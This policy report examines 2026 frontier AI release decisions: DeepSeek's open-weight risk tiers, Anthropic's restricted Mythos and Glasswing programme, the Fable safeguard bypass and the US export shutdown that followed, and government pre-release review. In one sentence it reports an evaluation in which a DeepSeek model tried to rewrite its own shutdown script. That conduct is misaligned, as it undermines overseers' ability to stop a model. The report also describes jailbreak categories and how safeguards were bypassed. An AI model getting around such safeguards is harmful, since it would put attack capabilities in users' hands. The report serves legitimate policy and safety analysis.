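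Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive promised in September that its chip unit, T-Head, would release the most powerful AI chips in China (Сизов, 2026, *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*). TechNode carried a report on 3 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving their chip budgets to domestic suppliers. The American limits will matter less if those chips are good enough for the largest training runs. Until then, developers have to choose between training better models and serving more customers, and open weights help only with serving customers.

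### Open weights and the case for restricted releases

Supporters of open weights argue that they give capable AI to people who would otherwise go without. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents open-weight models as affordable tools for poorer countries. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. DeepSeek adds that outside researchers can inspect an open model and that users depend less on a single supplier. The largest models need expensive hardware, which weakens the argument about access, but a local hosting company can spread that cost over many customers.

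Open weights also weaken the case for restricting a closed model of similar ability. A restriction keeps the closed model from both attackers and defenders, but attackers can download the open one. Moonshot's tests of hacking ability are an example. The company removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already free to download, solved 85.7 percent. Judging by this test, withholding a model as capable as K3.1 Pro would have denied little to a determined attacker.

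This argument applies only once a comparable open model exists. If the best open model is six or seven months behind a stronger model in cyber security, restricting the stronger model gives defenders about that long to repair their software. They may have longer if the restriction also prevents distillation.

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can withdraw them. Moonshot's released model solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3, which solved 33.3 percent. The company cannot recall the model if criminals find a use that the tests missed, and someone could train the missing material back into it. Safeguards on the developer's service don't protect copies that outsiders run themselves. In an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them, according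 to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised a broader objection in July, arguing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question, as Moonshot does on the other side.

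DeepSeek has tried to set a rule for when a model is too dangerous to publish. On 3 December it posted a policy summary that treats its online service and the release of weights as separate decisions. It would test models intended for open release without the service's filters in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), describes three levels of risk:

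- **L1:** The model is weaker in the area than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** It equals or beats the best open-weight model but not the frontier models. DeepSeek must first analyse how close it comes to a set of red lines.
- **L3:** It equals or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek will publish it only if the analysis shows an ample margin of safety.

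DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve open releases at L2 and above, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Its members come from the company's own teams, and it can invite outside experts.

These levels depend on what other companies have already released. If Moonshot published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model at L2 could drop to L1 even though its abilities hadn't changed. This is a reasonable way to judge only how much harm one more release would add. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve, and freely available models could become much more capable without anyone deciding that the overall increase was safe. DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the company will apply the rule in this form.

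## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered only to selected organisations

Anthropic made a similar decision about a closed model eight months before DeepSeek posted that policy. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a version with stronger safeguards to the public, but it still reserves the less restricted version for users it has vetted.

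### The evidence behind the decision

Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) that the warning caused panic among executives and government officials.

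Anthropic also published a *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. It was the company's first for a model that the public could not buy. Anthropic restricted access largely because of the model's cyber abilities. Its own rules did not require this. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it assesses catastrophic risks, it judged that those risks remained low. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could lift it without breaking a commitment.

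Standard tests had become too easy to measure models' hacking ability well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, ten times each, and it solved them every time. In another benchmark, CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83 percent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

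In a harder test, Anthropic gave the model 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of the Firefox browser. It asked the model to turn them into exploits, working attacks that run the attacker's own code. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work, whereas Mythos Preview did it reliably. But almost every success used the same two bugs, and Anthropic had removed the sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such attacks and that a real attacker would also have needed to get past.

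Outside testers tried the model on simulated networks. It was the first frontier model to complete a particular attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help. However, the simulations had no active defenders, and the model failed on a network of the kind that controls industrial machinery. It also found no new way out of a sandbox that the testers had configured properly and kept up to date.

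The model's most important findings were in real software. By Anthropic's account, it discovered thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its skill came from general training in programming and reasoning, so any rival that improved its models at programming could expect a similar result.

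### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named the access programme Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), chip companies (Nvidia and Broadcom), security and networking firms (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco), Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, test finished software without seeing its source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

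The programme's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their requests with classifiers, separate systems that sorted risky requests into three groups: work with almost no honest use, such as writing computer worms; the development of exploits; and routine tasks, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers did not block any of these requests, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. The programme's safety therefore depended heavily on the choice of partners and on how well they protected their accounts.

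On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

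### Ten thousand flaws, and how many were real

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

No outside body has confirmed that total. The best independent check covers a separate search, in which Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six security research firms examined many of the results, and Anthropic checked a few itself.

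| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, examined by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those examined | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 75 |

About 91 percent of the examined flaws were real, a good result for an automated search, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. The same correction might not apply to the partners' 10,000, because the partners know their own code and may have checked their findings before counting them.

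Anthropic also cited results from other organisations. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This is especially strong evidence that the model was useful, because Mozilla's engineers thought the flaws were worth fixing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks.

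Flaws were fixed much more slowly than they were found. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that as of June, open-source maintainers had been told of 1,596 flaws and had fixed 97. In May, Anthropic had explained its own low count of fixes by saying that many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for preparing a fix, and that some had probably made repairs without announcing them. It also acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and some asked it to slow down.

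### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were strong enough. The company credited months of work on them, but that does not explain why its assessment changed so much in a week. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out the reversal, which came less than three months after the first announcement.

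Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, are the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. It also planned to offer selected biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

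Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also caught harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, though a security researcher would have triggered them far more often. In an external contest lasting over 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them in time, so it began keeping business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days.

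A US export order interrupted access to both models later in June, but Anthropic kept the pairing for later versions. It released version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but its safeguards still block riskier steps such as building an exploit. Most of Anthropic's applications now send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*.

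Anthropic publishes only one direct comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. The difference comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so customers outside the restricted fields lose very little. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic gives scores for Mythos but not for Fable. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and 85.1 percent on designing proteins that bind to a target. The gap in cybersecurity is probably large. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it with blocking on and no fallback model.

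### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic also shares Mythos's results without giving users direct access to the model. On 21 August 2026, it announced that Mythos 5 would run scans in Claude Security, a product for business customers (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Customers submit their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This is safer than direct access, and Anthropic doesn't have to vet each customer as closely as a Glasswing partner. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

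Security teams that need the model itself can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. The program first covered Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic extended it to Mythos and divided it into three tiers, and Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. Anthropic describes the rules in *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
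|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking suspected flaws | organisations and individuals | none by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | authorised mock attacks and exploit development | organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 |

An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. In April, only selected organisations could use the model. Higher tiers have stricter requirements. Red teams, which attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, must show evidence of their expertise. Their employers must attest that they run background checks, control staff devices and use phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized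 Access with the US government.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage at every tier. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to work on its clients' systems. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

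Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as open to organisations doing beneficial biomedical research. The head-start argument is weaker in biology because nobody can patch the human body against a new virus the way a software company can repair a flaw and send its customers the fix. The main reason to restrict biological abilities is to keep them from people who would misuse them, and that reason still applies after defenders have had a few months to prepare.

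### Was the head start worth the restriction?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders "a head start". The company expected other developers to build similar models and perhaps release them without safeguards. If defenders searched their software first, attackers would have fewer flaws left to find. This argument holds only if the danger is real and defenders fix the flaws before attackers gain similar capabilities.

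DeepLearning.AI's article doubts Anthropic's motives and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both this launch and OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. It argues that Anthropic had little to lose by holding back a model that already outperformed its rivals, and that the warnings created interest in whatever it sold next. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defends the decision to restrict access. He agrees that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but argues that OpenAI was acting on a general precaution, whereas releasing Mythos would have given attackers exploits for nearly all the world's software.

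The outside checks mostly support Mowshowitz. The flaws were real, even if Anthropic may well have wanted publicity too, and GPT-2 had nothing comparable to 271 repairs in a single browser. But Anthropic's first figures made the danger look somewhat greater than it was, since more than a third of the examined flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. The company also acknowledged in May that many models already on general sale could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

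It is harder to establish how long the advantage lasted. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI seems to have been faster. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61 percent on CyScenarioBench, almost the same as Mythos 5.1 at 61.7. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at cyber tasks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if GPT-6 Cyber is based on the same model, the gap was about five months. The scores are only roughly comparable because each company's score comes from different tasks.

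A rival company that matches Mythos Preview's abilities does not end defenders' head start if it also restricts access. OpenAI, for example, was already vetting users for versions of its models with fewer safeguards. Freely downloadable models are a greater threat to the head start. In October the best of them was six or seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, about level with the leading closed models of March or April, around the time Mythos Preview was announced. If the comparison left out Mythos Preview, which most outsiders could not test, defenders may have had more time.

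The critics were right that rivals would catch up soon, but this only limits the value of the restriction and doesn't make it pointless. Anthropic had assumed they would, and half a year is enough to repair a lot of software. The low number of repairs is a more serious problem. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of perhaps 3,900 serious open-source flaws, or about 2 percent. Anthropic's August announcement gave no new total. Even a finished patch helps only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to attack everyone else. More money and staff for maintainers might have protected more people than a longer restriction.

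The restriction also gave Anthropic power over who was protected. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Security companies had a commercial reason to want access, since a firm with Mythos could offer services that its competitors could not. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the launch partners, while many competitors had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Axios points out that selective access lets an AI company keep dangerous abilities from attackers and still make money from them.

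Anthropic has a good defence of limited access for widely used software, because when the maintainers of Linux or Firefox repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But this does little for a hospital or town council whose weak point is its own badly configured network. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had given access to about 200 organisations by then.

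The criteria published in October are fairer than a list of partners chosen in private, because applicants can see what they have to prove. But Anthropic still makes the decisions, and the US government helps review applications for the top tier, even those from other countries. In April the company suggested that an independent body might be best suited to such work in the medium term, but eight months later applicants still apply to Anthropic.

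## Claude Fable 5: a public model withdrawn by a US export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for every customer. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

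### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had notified the government of the 9 June launch several times in advance and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

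Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. in Washington they gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to a source at the company. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

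| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | on public sale | open to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | off for all customers | off for all customers |
| 26 June | still off | approved for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | back on public sale worldwide | back for approved US organisations, with talks on adding other partners |

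### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

In theory, Americans could have kept using both models. The order applied to "foreign persons", a legal term for people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and for organisations not incorporated in the United States. It therefore covered a British engineer on a work visa in Texas but not an American living in London.

An online service can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their citizenship. ISACA, an association for information technology professionals, points out that blocking people by nationality requires knowing every user's identity. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem, because many of them employ foreigners. A company's software might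 also pass requests from foreign staff to Fable without Anthropic knowing who wrote them.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. When Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June, it exempted the foreign employees of both Anthropic and the approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time.

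### How an export rule can reach a hosted model

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department relied on this rule to cover foreign users and employees inside the country.

Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but has never issued one this broad.

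The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the export regulations that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

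The main legal doubt is whether remote use of a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

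Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes a reply Commerce could make, that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make access to ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

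Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to use equipment for cyberattacks. The controls would then cover ordinary users, because they receive the answers. But the order named the two models, not particular kinds of answer, and did not identify any controlled equipment that the answers would help someone use.

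The order's reach is also hard to reconcile with its second legal ground, the rule on military intelligence. That rule concerns specific countries, but the order covered a Canadian lawyer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

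Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the actual technology. Controlling them would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers, who never receive the weights, so it would have done nothing about a customer who got past Fable's safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had less reason to decide the question.

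### The dispute over Amazon's findings

Lutnick's letter said that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but it did not describe the jailbreak. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had found a way around the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The administration then imposed the control "reluctantly", in Sacks's words.

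Officials also seem to have worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This could help explain why the order covered both models, although Amazon's researchers had tested only Fable's safeguards.

Amazon has said little in public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the research as a bypass that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Security workers use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and to test a repair, but an attacker can also build on it.

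Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later repeated the work with other models. Several found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested could write the same proof of concept, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had been selling for months.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, largely agreed with Anthropic. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that Fable could write proofs of concept but only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He also said a user could not give Fable all of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and ask for every security flaw. Stamos organised an open letter calling for the order to be withdrawn, and nearly 150 security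 leaders had signed it by 16 June.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need every day. Her opinion is valuable because few outsiders saw the report, though Anthropic showed it to her.

In response to the comparison with weaker models, a government official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's abilities. On this view, the danger was that someone who could bypass Fable's safeguards in a small way might find a way to reach the much stronger abilities behind them. The concern is reasonable, but the published evidence shows only the small bypass.

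Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the researchers' view is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown.

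### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The two sides also disagreed about how much a single jailbreak proves. Fable's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as developing exploits. They also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

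A **minor** jailbreak gets a request through the safety margin but does not reach the dangerous abilities. A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous ability. A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified Amazon's finding as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

This distinction matters because probably no developer's safeguards can stop every jailbreak, as Anthropic acknowledged when it released Fable 5. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any model could stay on sale. But a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, since an attacker may need only one ability. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak also gave US officials reason to take a new bypass seriously.

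### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Chosen agencies will be able to test these models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

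Lutnick's letter of 30 June left open the possibility of another shutdown. Commerce could require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposal, assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria.

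| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools can do the same | it greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | it works on a single flaw | it works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | it takes skill and many attempts | it works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | it takes months of specialist work to find | it is already public |

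The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in widely used software and made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

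By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably score zero or close to it, given Anthropic's tests on weaker models. The scale is therefore useful for deciding which reports are urgent, but it could miss a bypass that produces nothing new and may still show that a safeguard is weaker than its developer believed. Government officials would also want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

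### What users lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have rebuilt their businesses around it. Those who had moved quickly suffered most. According to TechSpot, Legion said each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. The company was suing, so it had an interest in describing the harm strongly.

Other companies had to find every program that sent requests to Fable and redirect it to another model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that some software automatically adopts a developer's latest model, so a company might depend on Fable without having chosen it. Opus 4.8 was still available as a substitute, but some businesses would have to check a new model against their own rules and promises to customers before using it.

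When Fable returned, most of Anthropic's paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that they had to buy credits. Mythos users outside the approved American organisations had to wait longer for access. The episode damaged trust among foreign customers, who had seen the US government cut off their access to a commercial product overnight.

### Should a government be able to recall a model?

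Anthropic does not object to a recall power in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find that it poses unacceptable risks. Developers lose money when they withdraw a product, so they have a reason to play down its faults. A dangerous model could also do serious harm while officials held a public consultation.

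Voluntary cooperation may not be enough for such cases. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the directive, set up a voluntary process for government review before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had tools to limit their models if they did not. The June order probably made cooperation more attractive, but a developer that cooperates out of fear of an arbitrary penalty might not get any better at preventing misuse.

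Commerce had no published standard for deciding when a model was unsafe or what its developer had to do to restore access. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for these criteria on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models in the same way and whether it had followed the consultation process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said that the law did not require them to.

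The lack of a standard made it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of revenge. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the view that Anthropic had invited such treatment by describing Mythos as so dangerous. If the government had applied a published test to every developer, it could have answered suspicions of a political motive with evidence.

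Critics also feared that the order would punish useful work. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026), Stamos said the order set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. A developer worried about a recall might remove abilities that defenders use to find and repair flaws, while attackers could still use freely downloadable models.

These objections apply more to this use of the recall power than to having such a power. Congress could allow emergency orders but require the government to show its evidence to an independent assessor, apply the same test to all developers and let an order expire unless a court extends it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the problem. For example, officials might set a deadline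 for a repair before they order a shutdown.

Representative Ted Lieu, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, later co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to include a way to shut down their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an article opposing the idea. Anthropic already had the technical means to withdraw a hosted model, and used them within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Congress has not yet decided who may order such a shutdown or how much evidence they need.

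## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: releases reviewed first by the US government

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. OpenAI agreed to take part. It released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. The stronger GPT-6 Astra followed in September, again starting with selected organisations. The White House says the process is voluntary, but critics on both left and right call it a licensing system with secret rules.

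### How the review is meant to work

The order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to design the process. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), contains four main steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
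2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

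Agencies have to build the benchmark, but developers can decline to take part in the other steps. Under another clause, this part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the clause was a response to fears during drafting that federal review could become an approval process.

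According to Just Security, the 30-day period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for anyone else. News reports often describe the period instead as a wait before public release. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March, partners could have the model by 31 March, but the public might get it in April, in the autumn or not at all.

The order doesn't specify who can be a trusted partner either. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as organisations that agencies should help to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

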